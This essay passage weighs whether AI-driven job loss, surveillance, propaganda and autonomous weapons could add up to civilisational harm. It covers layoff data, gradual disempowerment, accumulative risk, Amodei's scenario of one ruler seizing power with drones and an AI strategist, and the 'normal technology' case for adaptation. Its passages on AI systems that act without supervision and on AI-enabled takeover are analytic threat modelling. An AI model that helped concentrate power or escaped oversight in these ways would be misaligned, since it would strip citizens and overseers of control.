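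The count could be too high or too low. A company that overhired may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, because investors like to hear that it is becoming more efficient. But the count omits jobs that companies never advertised or left empty when somebody resigned. Monthly numbers also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November in its own tally. Even the May figure was only about 2.4 per cent of a typical month's layoffs.

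Goldman Sachs has also used a model to estimate AI's overall effect on employment, which should capture some of the missing jobs. In June 2026 AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach danych przekroczyło trend* (2026). Unemployment would rise from 4 to 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range, if about 10 million more people were out of work. At 11,000 a month, that would take more than 75 years, even if nobody who lost a job found another. But supporters of the case expect losses to accelerate. If the rate doubled every year, unemployment would reach 10 per cent in a little over six years, around the end of 2032.

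The job market is already weak in some industries. Employment in American call centres is 39 per cent below its earlier trend, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). The layoff rate in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, rose to 2.7 per cent in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). Across the whole economy, however, layoffs were at their lowest in more than two years.

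Surveys of employers give mixed results. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and published the results in December 2026. Infobae reported that 11 per cent of those using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of those not using it. Only 9 per cent of the AI users that cut staff said AI had played a major part. But *AI impact on employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), based on a survey by the financial data company S&P Global, reported that the share of businesses cutting jobs because of AI exceeded the share adding them by 5 percentage points worldwide. A year earlier the balance had been neutral or slightly positive.

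Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). This doesn't contradict Amodei, whose prediction extends to 2030, but the national figures so far show little sign that it is coming true.

### Young workers

If companies replace junior staff first, job losses should appear among new workers long before they affect total employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for this pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using the payroll company ADP's monthly records on millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment before and after generative AI spread in late 2022.

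Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. An update later that year put the fall at 16 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer a similar fall. The researchers suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge graduates bring, but not the practical knowledge people pick up over years on the job. They also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it.

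Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies, so a company shrinking overall could not produce the result. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms, which had hired too many people during the pandemic. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and if companies responded by cutting junior office jobs first, the data would look much the same.

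The Bank of Korea found an even more lopsided pattern in South Korea's pension records. Between July 2022 and July 2025, jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, and 208,000 of those were in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, 146,000 of them in exposed industries. South Korea has fewer young people every year and more people in their fifties, which explains part of both changes. The bank's figures compare whole industries, so they can't establish that the companies using AI were the ones that stopped hiring.

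Other researchers have looked for an effect and found none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out an average effect larger than about 1 per cent on either in the first two years after ChatGPT appeared. In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of jobs people do was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

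These results can be true together because graduates starting out in software are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in their employment barely affects an average across all ages. The OECD survey fits this explanation. Among employers who said AI had contributed to staff cuts, 47 per cent reported that inexperienced workers suffered more, and only 9 per cent reported the reverse. But employers reporting such cuts make up just 1.7 per cent of companies that use AI. The OECD had noted in July that young people's difficulties began before generative AI, according to Journal du Net's *L'OCDE affirme que l'IA ne provoque pas de "baisse généralisée" de l'emploi* (2026).

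AI has probably made it harder for young people to start in some professions. This could be the first stage of pyramid replacement or of an ordinary adjustment, in which students choose other careers and companies find new uses for juniors. Evidence that experienced workers in exposed jobs were also losing work, and not finding it elsewhere, would better distinguish the two.

### New work and economists' forecasts

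In the past, new technology has created new kinds of work, and mass unemployment has not followed alarming estimates such as the 2013 one that put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. If AI can do each of these, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists. This argument is persuasive for AI that can do everything, but as long as AI fails at some things, people can still build new jobs around them.

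People also have to be able to get the new jobs. Technology workers whose jobs disappear take about a month longer than others to find work and lose more than 3 per cent of their real earnings, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* (2026). Many end up in more routine work. This hardship falls far short of being unable to live on wages.

Most economists expect a slow change. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace about 9 per cent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Spread evenly, that is 125,000 a month, which is 25 times the recent rate of AI layoffs but only about 8 per cent of all layoffs. The bank warns that many of the losses could come at once, because companies tend to automate during recessions. Employers that use AI expect even less change over the next year, with 71 per cent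 predicting no effect on their staff numbers, 19 per cent a rise and 9 per cent a fall, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to forecast the economy with and without assuming rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, the median economist expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 per cent to about 55 per cent by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or some 10 million lost jobs, and ageing would cause most of the rest. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected a decline only slightly larger than ageing alone would cause, so AI's effect would presumably be even smaller if progress were slow.

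Even in the economists' rapid forecast, most adults are still in the workforce a generation from now, whereas wages collapse within about three years in Korinek and Suh's fastest simulation. The gap may exist because the economists expect obstacles outside the laboratory to hold AI back, such as regulation, customers' preferences and the time it takes to build robots. Or they may be relying too much on a history in which machines never came close to doing everything. Their forecast also measures how many people are in the workforce rather than what they earn, so it would miss a future in which most people keep working for very little.

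### What happens when rulers don't need workers

The 10–20 per cent unemployment that Amodei warns of would fall well short of labour collapse. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country's institutions survived. The claim that job loss could disable a civilisation depends on Drago and Laine's argument about power.

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Governments usually build schools, roads and fair courts partly because these make people more productive, and productive people pay more tax. A government funded by oil doesn't need that tax. Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar natural resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and 109 of every 1,000 infants still died in 2010. Oman spent heavily on public services,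 and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

According to research that Drago and Laine cite, Oman's rulers spent the money because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine think AI would remove that fear, since a government with good enough surveillance and autonomous drones could defeat any uprising. Strikes would also be ineffective if nobody needed people's work. In 1980 striking shipyard workers in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, but a strike would not halt production in an automated shipyard.

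Norway is the more encouraging example. It put its oil money into a public fund that now holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most successful democracies. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had honest courts and a working democracy before it found oil, and that few countries have these advantages. But the richest democracies, including most of those likely to gain from AI, are closer to Norway than to Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study that found strong democracies mostly avoided political damage after discovering oil.

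Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most retired people produce little that anyone can tax, yet democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote. People can have power without being economically useful. (Pensioners do have an advantage that the permanently unemployed might lack, since nearly every worker has ageing parents and expects to grow old.)

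Governments could find the money to support people without work. Amodei suggests paying workers the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, giving companies tax breaks for keeping staff, and, if job loss becomes permanent, paying everyone a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. Giving every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, or roughly 13 per cent of national income. If labour's share of national income fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the owners of capital would gain nearly twice that amount, even without economic growth. A single adult could hardly live on $12,000, but a family of four would have $48,000.

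Getting hold of that money would be harder. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, mostly from wages, so the government would lose income just as more people needed help. It would have to tax AI companies or their owners instead, and Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed them heavily could fall behind its rivals. Many countries have no large AI company to tax. India's outsourcing industry employs more than 5 million people, and if American software replaced them, the profits would mostly be taxable in the United States.

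Labour collapse therefore becomes civilisational harm only if wages fail and governments can't or won't replace them. Voters would have the best chance of securing replacement income while employers still needed them, but at 4 per cent unemployment most have little reason to demand it. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

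## The case that the four are one process

Automation could let a government do without people as soldiers, police and taxpayers, so labour collapse is hard to separate from the other pathways. Some writers conclude that all four dangers belong to a single process, but they describe that process in three different ways. In accumulative risk, many harms weaken a society until a shock breaks it. In gradual disempowerment, institutions keep working but, because they no longer need people, stop serving them. In a seizure of power, one ruler uses several AI tools together to take control.

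Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts them in one category. It defines the category as accumulative risk, but its example is one of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. The difference matters because accumulative risk ends in a breakdown, while gradual disempowerment could cost people their influence in a country that looks richer every year.

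### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk as a series of disruptions, each of "lower-severity", that ends in a collapse from which society can't recover. Many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions make one another worse. In decisive risk, one abrupt event does the damage. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them, so that a single cause affects every part of society at once.

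Kasirzadeh takes the steps from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect each other. A small disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. It then grows, either because failing parts overload their neighbours or because other systems build on the faulty output and feed it back. Finally, the whole system reaches a critical threshold, where one more small disturbance changes it suddenly.

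Electricity grids have failed in this way. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, a software fault kept an alarm system silent, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. But most had it back within two days. The steps explain how a small fault becomes a large failure, but a collapse is permanent only if nobody can repair the damage.

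### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of dictatorships, so people censor themselves even when nobody is watching.

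Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a proper basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and trade has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology and finance.

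Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to cooperate on repairs. Faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

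In this scenario, deepfakes, surveillance and job loss are closely connected and cause most of the weakening. The trigger is a cyberattack, which is not one of the four pathways. Autonomous weapons hardly feature, although AI may be used in the wars at the end.

The scenario is a thought experiment and comes with no probabilities. Kasirzadeh's point that the five problems aren't independent weakens the objection that too many things have to go wrong. As an illustration, if the problems were independent and each had an even chance of becoming severe, all five would do so only about 3 per cent of the time. If the first had an even chance and each of the others had an 80 per cent chance once the ones before it had happened, the figure would be about 20 per cent. The result depends on how strongly each problem raises the chance of the next, and the scenario assumes strong links without measuring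 them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Disempowerment can happen gradually, without a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to keep running, so they benefit from keeping people fed, educated and reasonably content. The paper says this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

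Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Someone can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas all want wages, and because the customer has wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, so what ordinary people want shapes much of what businesses do. If AI did the work, most of the money now paid in wages would go elsewhere, and businesses would cater to whoever received it.

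Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that ruined everyone who held them would tend to die out with those people, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people see could keep such beliefs alive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues mention deepfakes in this context, along with propaganda bots and artificial romantic partners, as dangers that societies have not yet built up "cultural antibodies" against.

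States need people as taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the need for police and soldiers and make protest easier to stop. On this view, all four pathways involve AI replacing people, whether in paid work, in armies, in surveillance, or in making the pictures and stories a society shares.

This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asked. A company adopts AI because its competitors have, and a ministry adopts it because it is cheaper than employing clerks. Attempts to fix one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the state for that income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they say that "no one has a concrete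 plausible plan" for stopping the process.

They describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even rich by today's standards, but have little say in what the economy or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome is hard to call civilisational harm, since hospitals, courts and shops might all work better than before. It would count only if elections, protest and the other ways to correct a government had stopped having any effect.

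### One ruler with all the tools

Dario Amodei's version of the case attributes the process to people who might use very powerful AI to seize or keep power. Part of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, lists the tools they could combine. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

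Surveillance would find opponents, and propaganda would reduce their number. For propaganda, Amodei has in mind AI companions that get to know someone over years and gradually shape all their opinions. Millions or billions of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen within the country. An AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", would work out how to use the other three.

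Each tool makes up for a weakness in the others. A list of dissidents is of little use without someone to arrest them, and a drone army needs such a list to identify its targets. Amodei's main worry about the drones is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". In March 2026 he warned that a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026).

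Two of the four pathways fit this argument less well. The propaganda that worries Amodei is mostly long conversation, which need not involve a single deepfake. Job loss is a separate danger in the essay, where extreme wealth lets a few people control policy while everyone else loses economic leverage. (John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American output at its peak. Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, was already a larger share when the essay came out.)

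The essay also ranks who might seize power. China's Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including Amodei's own. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but absolutely ban them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

Critics have attacked this ranking. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls the case for arming the American government against China "strange", because Amodei concedes that the Chinese people themselves would probably suffer most from their government's AI. His position is more consistent than that suggests, since he also fears that one country could use AI to conquer others. Other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, or point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according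 to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A company that sells AI to one side has an obvious interest in who counts as the threat. That is a good reason to distrust the order of the list, but it doesn't affect whether the tools would work together.

In reply to objections, Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never offer a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Other countries could build defences only if they had comparably powerful AI, and the leading country might pull further ahead by using its AI to design the next generation. Even a balance between great powers might leave each free to repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

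This assumes enormous numbers of AIs far more capable than human experts, and factories able to build the drones. With weaker AI or fewer drones, a ruler would still need a great many willing people.

### What happens to the question of which comes first

| Version | What joins the pathways | How it ends | What matters instead of "which first?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | They wear down the same society | Collapse after a shock | Total damage, and how fast people repair it |
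| Gradual disempowerment | AI takes over roles that people filled | People lose their influence, perhaps amid growing wealth | How soon institutions can do without human work |
| Seizure of power | One ruler uses several tools together | Rule that nobody can overthrow | Who gets the tools, and who can stop them |

If the accumulative view of risk is right, it matters less which of the four harms comes first. A society would collapse when the combined damage from all sources reached a limit, and identifying the harm that pushed it past that limit would explain very little. The order is still useful, because a government with a limited budget has to know which harm is growing fastest and which is cheapest to reduce.

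Labour is central to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues give equal weight to the economy, culture and the state, and argue that harm in one worsens the others, but in all three the harm starts when AI does work that people used to do. This can happen without mass unemployment. A country could automate its army, tax office and newspapers and still have full employment, with people working in cafés and care homes.

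In a seizure of power, it would matter less whether drones or surveillance matured first than whether the same person controlled both. Two countries with the same technology could therefore face very different risks, depending on how many officials, judges and engineers had to agree before anybody could use it.

### Ord's decisive moment

Kasirzadeh quotes and rejects Toby Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", a view that counts against both gradual versions. The disagreement is partly about words. The 2040 scenario contains a decisive event, the attack on the power grids, and Ord could call that the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh would reply that a healthy society would have survived the attack, so anyone who studied only the attack would miss most of the cause. The definition matters in practice because it affects where people look for risks.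 Kasirzadeh wants central control of the most advanced AI to prevent decisive catastrophes. She also wants a network of separate bodies to track smaller harms across different parts of society, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

Ord is also less strict elsewhere. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord contrasts nuclear war, which would be sudden, with climate change, "a gradual, continuous process". His book *The Precipice* (2020) also discusses worlds that nobody wants but people can't coordinate to leave, which is close to gradual disempowerment. If people lose the ability to reverse their situation on a particular day, that day is the decisive point of failure, even if daily life continues and nobody notices for years.

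### Thresholds and recovery

Nobody has said where the critical threshold lies. Kasirzadeh leaves that to later work, along with the warning signs that a society is approaching it and the models needed to predict how the harms interact. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to track by arguing that complexity is an advantage, because it shows that people should monitor the connections between harms as well as each harm alone. This research programme is sensible, but until somebody carries it out, almost any bad news can seem to fit the hypothesis.

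A vague threshold also makes precaution difficult. In a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers regulators who forbid any step that carries a large enough chance of disaster. Each new AI system adds very little risk and may bring real benefits, so they approve one after another. If 1,000 systems each added a one in 10,000 chance of collapse, the combined chance would be almost 10 per cent, although no single decision looked reckless. Regulators who judged all 1,000 together might refuse, but the rule doesn't specify whether to judge systems individually or together.

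Recovery is the harder problem. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and modern countries recover from wars, depressions and epidemics. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that disrupted the whole planet. But those connections also help with recovery, as they did when they let scientists share the virus's genetic code within weeks and develop vaccines within a year.

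Vredenburgh has a better explanation of why societies might not correct themselves in time. Banks ran down their cash reserves for years before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank in trouble could borrow from others, so small failures did little harm and gave nobody a reason to tighten the rules. The system looked robust until it was close to breaking. A string of small AI failures that everyone absorbs might likewise not frighten people into action the way an accident at a nuclear power station does.

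The same crisis is also an example of recovery. Millions of people lost their jobs and homes, but governments rescued the banks, made them hold more capital, and began regular stress tests, in which a central bank works out whether each bank would survive an imagined shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests for the damage AI could do to society.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage to a society each year, the society repairs 10 per cent of its damage each year, and it collapses above 60 points. Damage rises towards 50 points and levels off. The society can survive at that level indefinitely, but a shock of little more than 10 points would make it collapse, when it could once have survived a shock five times as large. If repair then slows to 5 per cent a year, damage passes 60 points within five years without any shock.

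The harms could therefore damage a civilisation without growing, if people get worse at repairing them. Kasirzadeh expects people to get worse at this, because each new disruption leaves a society less able to correct itself. People who distrust the news and fear the police would plausibly be slower to fix things, but the paper doesn't measure this.

### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment both leave out politics. In both accounts, each harm reinforces the next while people mostly watch. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat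 are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower everybody. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, and the United States mostly leaves companies alone. These differences could lead to different outcomes.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in that example resistance only provokes the government into more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that those who refuse to replace people with AI would lose out to those who don't. They argue that countries would likewise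 fall behind their rivals if they kept people in charge of defence and the economy.

So the disagreement is about how much a country loses by keeping people in charge. Europe could keep them in charge for as long as its voters wanted if that only slowed its economy slightly, but not if it meant defeat in war. Neither side has an estimate of the loss. The example of the machine-breakers is also doubtful reassurance, since they lost, in part because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them.

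Jedlička does not find resistance reassuring either. The paper describes a possible conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. It calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect powerful AI. This break could come before such AI exists. If that is right, fear of labour collapse could cause civilisational harm sooner than the collapse itself would.

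### What would count against each version

The accumulative risk hypothesis would look weaker if societies kept recovering from similar shocks as quickly as before while AI spread. Ecologists have found that some systems, such as lakes, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. A comparable measure for societies might be how long a country takes to restore services after a cyberattack or settle a disputed election. Slower recovery would support the hypothesis only if it appeared in several areas at once and other causes, such as underfunding, didn't explain it.

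Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of gradual disempowerment, including labour's share of output, a separate share for AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The labour share alone is a poor test because it was falling long before modern AI. These measures also track how much people contribute, while the theory is about how much influence they have. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a country where AI did most of the work for decades and voters still regularly replaced their governments and changed government policy. Pensioners already keep their influence without working, but their economies still need other people's labour.

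A prosperous country with high growth and regular elections would not refute the theory by itself, because relative disempowerment could occur in such a country. Testing the theory would require predicting in advance which decisions voters will no longer be able to make, and by when.

The argument about seizing power is easier to check. If it is right, a government will need the cooperation of fewer and fewer people to use force against its own population. Anyone with access could count these people, from the official who signs the order to the technicians who keep the drones flying. If armies automated heavily and the number stayed in the thousands, with courts and legislatures still able to intervene, then either Amodei's main fear was wrong or people acted to prevent what he feared.

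## The case that societies adapt in time

Societies might notice the damage from AI and respond before any pathway crosses its threshold. The best-known argument that they will have time is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", and expect AI to transform economies over decades. They argue that a capability is not the same as its use, that use spreads only as fast as organisations change, and that this delay gives people time to build defences.

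Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, massive job losses in particular occupations and the erosion of trust among AI's serious risks, though they think these are unlikely to be existential. They don't claim that societies are sure to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

### Capability is not use

An AI model can pass a test years before anyone relies on it for the related work. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. It tests little of the skill needed to prepare a case, where lawyers can reasonably disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easiest tasks to score are usually the least like real professional work, so test results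 make change look closer than it is.

A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already found. Failures like this make people cautious about using AI where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and colleagues examined about 50 ways of predicting people's behaviour, such as scores for criminal risk, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old.

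AI has improved enormously since GPT-4, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they think most of the obstacles are outside the technology, so better models won't remove them.

### Use spreads at the speed of organisations

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the route from laboratory to society into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. In the adaptation stage, people might come to expect software made for each person, and companies would have to change how they work.

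For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity's effect barely showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam power with electric power in the same building. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

AI use has been shallow as well as widespread. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. (Each figure is a quarter of the matching share of hours, so the estimate assumes that AI makes an hour's work about 25 per cent more productive.)

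Use has grown since then, and by February 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. They conclude that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object to that comparison because a computer was expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think AI may even have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. The number of weekly users is a poor guide either way, since someone who asks for a recipe counts the same as someone who hands over half a job.

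### What people could do with the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to build resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Phishing shows why they prefer this to restricting AI. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a shop or a thief, but an email filter, a safer browser or a trained employee can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message.

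Regulators can sometimes build such defences quickly. Automated trading helped crash American share prices in May 2010, and within five weeks regulators had approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom, argues more generally that new technological risks usually resemble old ones and that workable remedies are closer than either alarmists or their opponents admit.

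A review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to regulation don't apply to laws on present harms, including deepfakes and labour displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. They think the knowledge has already spread too far, and that a society relying on a single barrier is helpless once somebody gets past it. A licensing system strict enough to keep AI away from criminals would also give the government more power over who may use it, which is a further reason for caution given the risk of mass surveillance.

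The weak point is that most of these defences don't exist yet. The vast majority of 386 experts surveyed for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) said people need to build a coordinated system of resilience, and 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that governments have done so little because resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

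Their own comparison of self-driving cars with social media shows that delay doesn't guarantee defences, because even twenty years is enough to fix a problem only if people can agree on what it is. After an accident, people can usually tell whether a self-driving car failed, and the company suffers at once. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful competitor Waymo. By contrast, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

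### The position in late 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argued that human and organisational change limits the pace of AI's impact more than AI's capabilities do. They rejected two views, the first being the expectation of many heads of AI companies that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second is held by defenders of existing professions and rules, who know the obstacles well but treat them as a reason to change nothing. The position they consider missing takes both AI and the obstacles seriously.

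Their biggest change was in how they treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that they had hardly discussed it because better technical design couldn't remove outside obstacles, and they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it. By November 2026 it was the first question on their research agenda. They still favour resilience, which they call the "most neglected component" of defence against AI risks, but now say more plainly that institutions need serious reform.

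That reform could weaken the original argument. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, and they want to know how to make trials faster. If reformers speed up hospitals, ministries and courts in the same way, they will also shorten the delay that was supposed to give people time to respond. They could reply that only some delays protect people, but somebody would have to identify those before removing the ones that waste time.

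### Four earlier warnings

People have been making predictions about these pathways for more than ten years. Four of the best known are a 2013 study of automation by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, the technologist Aviv Ovadya's warnings of an "infocalypse", and a ranking of AI crimes that University College London (UCL) published in 2020.

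| Warning | By when | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation | "Perhaps a decade or two", or roughly 2023 to 2033 | American employers have added about 20 million jobs |
| Open letter: autonomous weapons will be feasible | "Years, not decades" | A Turkish company unveiled the Kargu drone in 2017, but evidence of autonomous attacks is thin |
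| Ovadya: people will give up trying to tell true from false | No firm date | Convincing fakes are cheap, but courts and elections still work |
| UCL: audio and video impersonation is among the gravest of 20 AI crimes | Within 15 years | Criminals use it, for a small part of recorded losses |

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was an estimate of the share of jobs that machines would become technically able to do, not a forecast of unemployment. They asked AI researchers whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend the answers to 702. They said they were not predicting how many jobs would actually go, but many people who repeated the number left that out. Events since then support the first premise, that machines may be able to do a job without being used for it, but they can't show that the estimate of what machines could do was wrong.

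The study did misjudge which jobs were most at risk. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94 per cent chance of automation but writers and application developers only about 4 per cent each, because they thought creative work would be hard to automate. Generative AI then proved good at writing text and code. Narayanan and Kapoor name copywriters and translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs by 2025. A government that had followed the ranking might have retrained accountants as programmers.

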